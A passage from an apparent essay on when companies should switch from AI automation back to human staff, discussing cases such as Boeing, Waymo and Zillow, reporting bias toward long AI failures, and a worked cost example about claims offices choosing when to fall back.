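| Boeing | About six years after the trouble began | Unfinished work | "Millions", including earlier losses | Drilling holes |
| Waymo | Days | Road incidents and a state order | None | City rides |

The times for Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Zillow are measured from launch, when the automation may still have been the better choice. A trigger's delay is measured from when the automation becomes the worse choice. The table would show three and a half years for Zillow whether it bought homes profitably for more than three years and then left within three months of the first bad purchase, or overpaid from the start.

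Boeing is the best candidate for a company that waited too long, because its trouble lasted for years. Even so, its managers may have had good reason each year to expect that engineers would fix the robots. Waymo and Commonwealth Bank acted quickly, but a regulator pushed Waymo and a union pushed Commonwealth Bank, so their reversals are weak evidence about the triggers that companies set for themselves.

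Newspapers are also more likely to report long AI failures than short ones. Suppose 100 claims offices use the break-even rule, and each AI has one bad spell. In 80 offices the AI recovers after two months, and nobody hears about it. In the other 20 the spell lasts a year, so each office loses $240,000 before paying another $240,000 to fall back. A reporter who finds only those 20 offices will conclude that they should have fallen back immediately.

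Leaving at once would have cost the 100 offices $24 million in total. Waiting cost them $19.2 million, because most of the bad spells were short. If only 60 of the spells had been short, waiting would have cost $26.4 million, more than leaving at once. The better choice therefore depends on how many spells are short, and nobody reports the short ones.

When a company doesn't announce a reversal, outsiders can't tell whether its AI works well, it has quietly rehired people under new job titles, or it is keeping a bad AI because it has lost the people who could replace it. A company in the last situation has no reason to announce it.

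It is just as hard to tell from rehiring whether a company switched back at the right time. A company that brings people back might have waited far too long, followed a sensible trigger and been unlucky, or even switched back too early, if the vendor fixed the AI a week later. An operator that wants to learn from its own fallback should therefore keep running the AI on a sample of cases after people take over, to see how long the poor performance would have lasted.
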